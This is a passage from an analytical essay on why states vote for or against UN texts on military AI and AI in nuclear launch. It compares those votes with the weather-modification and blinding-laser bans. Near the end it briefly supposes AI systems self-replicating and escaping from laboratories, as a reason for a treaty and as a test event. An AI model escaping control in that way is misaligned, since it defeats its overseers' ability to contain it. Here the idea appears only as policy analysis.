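If rivalry determines how states vote, rivals should tend to oppose each other. But the United States voted with Russia on AI in nuclear command, and India voted with Pakistan. China voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI and the United States voted against it, which fits the prediction, but nearly all of America's allies also voted in favour.

Changes over time are also hard to attribute to rivalry. The United States turned against UN texts on military AI in 2025, after a change of president but no obvious change in its competition with China. It cast the only vote against the 2026 text on small arms, and distrust of the sponsors is an unlikely reason, because Japan, a close ally, sponsored the text with Colombia and South Africa, according to 日本時事新聞.

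Hostility to the UN fits these votes better, though it has exceptions. In the same 2025 session, the United States said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the security of information technology, while insisting that the UN's new permanent forum on the subject should not add excessive costs. Both the distrust version and the forum explanation would have predicted an objection, since Washington competes intensely with China and Russia in cyberspace and the forum belongs to the UN. The exception is mild, however, because the resolution did not restrict anyone.

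Some votes fit too many explanations to help distinguish between them. In 2025 a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space passed in committee by 174 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel against, according to the UN General Assembly. China and Russia were among its sponsors, which fits the distrust version, but Britain and France also distrust Russia and voted in favour, so distrust alone doesn't explain the result. The cost version could also explain the US vote, because the United States has more to lose in space than most countries, especially if it puts missile interceptors there. So could objections to the UN as a forum, since the vote took place there.

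The Geneva talks offer a better test of whether forum matters, because states that objected to one forum could act in the one they preferred. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, voted separately against ten of its paragraphs, and said that the text pursued an "unacceptable goal" (Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024)). Russia has long argued that the subject belongs in the CCW. American officials had also warned in 2023 that a UN resolution should not undercut the work in Geneva.

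In Geneva in November 2026, both countries resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons even though each had a veto there. The choice of forum was therefore at most part of their objection. We can't conclude the same about nuclear launch, because nobody has offered the nuclear-armed states a text in a forum they control.

The votes support explanations based on which government is in power and whether a state has nuclear weapons more than any explanation based on the race between the United States and China. They are weaker evidence against the cost version of the race explanation than against the distrust version, because rivals can vote together when a text would restrict them both.

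### The weather-modification and blinding-laser bans

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban things that neither much wanted. For example, a 1977 convention banned using changes to the environment, including the weather, as a weapon.

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft flew about 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Laos and Vietnam, aiming to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Officials could not establish how much extra rain had fallen, and North Vietnam kept moving supplies. Newspapers revealed the operation in 1971 and 1972, and in 1973 the Senate urged the government to seek a treaty banning such operations.

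At a summit in July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to discuss the subject. A year later the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. States began signing the convention in May 1977, about five years after the main press reports, and it took effect in October 1978.

States gave up little by accepting the ban, partly because the negotiators made it narrow. It covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. A small rain-making mission might therefore be legal, while the convention clearly forbids causing earthquakes and redirecting hurricanes, which nobody knew how to do. Mexico, which would write resolution 80/23 almost fifty years later, objected that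 the threshold appeared to permit smaller attacks.

The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Both accepted this during the Cold War, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states always need verification. It fits Canfil's finding that states may want an early ban even without trust or a way to check compliance. Domestic politics delayed the convention but was not a real obstacle, since the Senate approved it unanimously in 1979.

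States had a little more to lose from the ban on blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then convened experts over several years to study it. The United States resisted because it was developing lasers that could damage eyes as well as enemy sensors, and feared that a ban might restrict the many lasers its forces used to measure distances and guide weapons.

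By 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a laser weapon that could injure eyes from up to three kilometres away. Campaigners had also publicised the American programmes. That September the Pentagon reversed its position, and in October it cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that was close to production. Days later, the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol took effect in 1998 with no provision for inspections.

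The protocol bans using these weapons and transferring them to others, but not building them. It also exempts accidental blinding by lasers with another legitimate military purpose. The United States could therefore keep the lasers it valued most. It did not join until 2009, more than thirteen years after the protocol was adopted, but it had already changed its own policy before the adoption.

The same 1995 conference also discussed landmines. Mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, so the demand for action was much stronger than for lasers, which had blinded very few people in war. But many armies relied on mines. The delegates agreed on lasers but deadlocked on mines, and in 1996 they accepted restrictions on mines that fell well short of a ban. The forum, the consensus rule and most of the governments were the same in both cases, so this is close to a controlled comparison,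 and it supports the cost version.

Weak demand can't explain why the laser ban came first, but it helps explain the timing. Press reports of weather modification in Vietnam came before the weather ban, and a laser weapon was on sale before the laser ban. In both cases a government was already using the technology or was about to. Automatic nuclear launch has had no comparable public episode since the Cold War. The 1971 seabed treaty is an exception, because no scare prompted it.

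Past treaties fit the distrust version better than they first appear to. The seabed treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the weather convention all date from the 1970s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good for the Cold War. The laser protocol came after the Cold War ended. Perhaps rivals accept bans that constrain them little only in such periods. If so, the friendlier meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 might give the nuclear ban a better chance than its record suggests.

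The weather ban took about five years from exposure to signature, and the laser ban took nine from the first proposal. Only two years have passed since Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024. A treaty on launch would not be late by either standard, though nobody is negotiating one now.

### States outside the race

States with no stake in the AI race behave differently from those competing in it. Of the 162 states without nuclear weapons that voted on resolution 80/23, 118 (73%) supported it, while none of the nine nuclear-armed states did. None of the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons is a leading AI power.

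Nearly every explanation predicts that countries without missiles or advanced drones will support limits on them. These countries give up nothing by doing so, have no command systems for inspectors to see, and may resent the privileges of countries that have the weapons. We learn more from states that are outside the AI race but have something else to lose.

Belgium helped to propose the negotiations on autonomous weapons but abstained on resolution 80/23. It isn't trying to lead in AI, so the race explains neither position. It belongs to NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons, so its government may hesitate to criticise how the United States runs them. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 and, according to Løvold, told the Geneva conference that one decision would determine the convention's credibility. Yet Pakistan, which has its own nuclear weapons, also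 abstained on resolution 80/23.

Belgium and Pakistan both seem readier to accept limits on weapons they don't depend on. This supports a broad cost explanation, in which each government considers its own military needs. It does not support the usual story about the United States and China, and it is little evidence about a narrow ban on automatic launch, which would require Belgium to give up nothing and Pakistan probably nothing.

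States can also make a treaty without the great powers. When talks on landmines deadlocked, governments that were willing to give them up negotiated a complete ban outside those talks and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The ban still had a practical effect, because many of the states that joined had mines to destroy. A treaty on AI and nuclear launch among states without nuclear weapons would have much less effect, because those states have no weapons to launch.

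A treaty on AI self-replication would be different, because a copy could escape from a company or laboratory in many countries. Governments outside the race could write one, or at least propose it at the UN, even if they expected the United States to refuse. Mexico wrote its nuclear resolution knowing how nuclear-armed states usually vote on such resolutions, and Austria has kept bringing autonomous weapons to the General Assembly despite Russian opposition. No government has made a similar effort on self-replication. This favours weak demand over both versions of the race explanation, although another possible reason is that diplomats find the subject unfamiliar and have no established UN body in which to raise it.

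### How much weight the cases can bear

Two historical bans are too few to establish a pattern, and we know about them because they succeeded. Governments may have privately discussed other low-cost bans and dropped them, leaving little trace. The UN votes amount to fewer independent cases than they appear to, because allies consult one another and the same few governments appear in every count.

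Resolution 80/23 covers more than launch, so a vote against it doesn't show how a state would vote on launch alone. The Geneva mandate contains so little that states could agree to it for incompatible reasons, some because they hope for a treaty in 2028 and others because they expect to prevent one.

The reasons states give may not be their real ones. In Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind, but other delegates suspected this was a tactic. A diplomat may also blame definitions or procedure because that is less embarrassing than admitting that the armed forces want the weapon. States' behavior after their stated objection is removed is better evidence, as with the move from the General Assembly to Geneva.

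### What would settle the questions

The best test of whether low-cost bans get further would be a General Assembly vote on a text confined to AI-initiated nuclear launch. The text should leave out early warning and planning. It should also invite states to negotiate a binding agreement, since several nuclear-armed states have already accepted the principle voluntarily. If the United States, China, Britain and France voted in favour, the main problem with resolution 80/23 was probably its breadth, and the cost version would gain a good deal of support. If they voted against, defenders of the cost version would have to show what those states stood to lose. Russia's vote would be harder to interpret because of Perimeter, its system for retaliating after a surprise attack.

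Separating rivalry from forum and status would require different sponsors to propose the same text. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could discuss the narrow ban among themselves. If they signed their own text after refusing an identical one from Mexico, authorship would have been the obstacle. If the United States and China each accepted the ban with other countries but not with each other, distrust would be the better explanation. If a future US administration voted for UN texts on AI while still competing with China, that would be strong evidence that the change in 2025 came from the administration then in office.

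A nuclear-armed state could test the verification explanation by proposing a short binding promise without inspections, like the weather convention, that left each country to check the others' compliance through its own intelligence gathering. If a rival responded by asking for access to command systems, that would support the explanation, while a refusal for some other reason would weaken it.

To answer the historical question, researchers would have to search diplomatic archives and list the bans that states proposed and then abandoned, even though these would have required little of them. If most of the failures came when relations between the rivals were poor, they would support the distrust version more strongly than two successful bans can. Weak demand would deserve more weight if most came when no accident or scandal had made the subject urgent.

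The most informative step a state outside the race, such as Brazil or Austria, could take would be to propose a draft resolution against uncontrolled AI self-replication, because the response would show whether the United States or China objects. A serious escape by an AI system would test the explanations more severely. If governments began drafting a ban within months, weak demand had probably held them back. If they wanted a ban and still could not agree on a narrow text, the case that distrust or verification problems prevent agreement would be much stronger.
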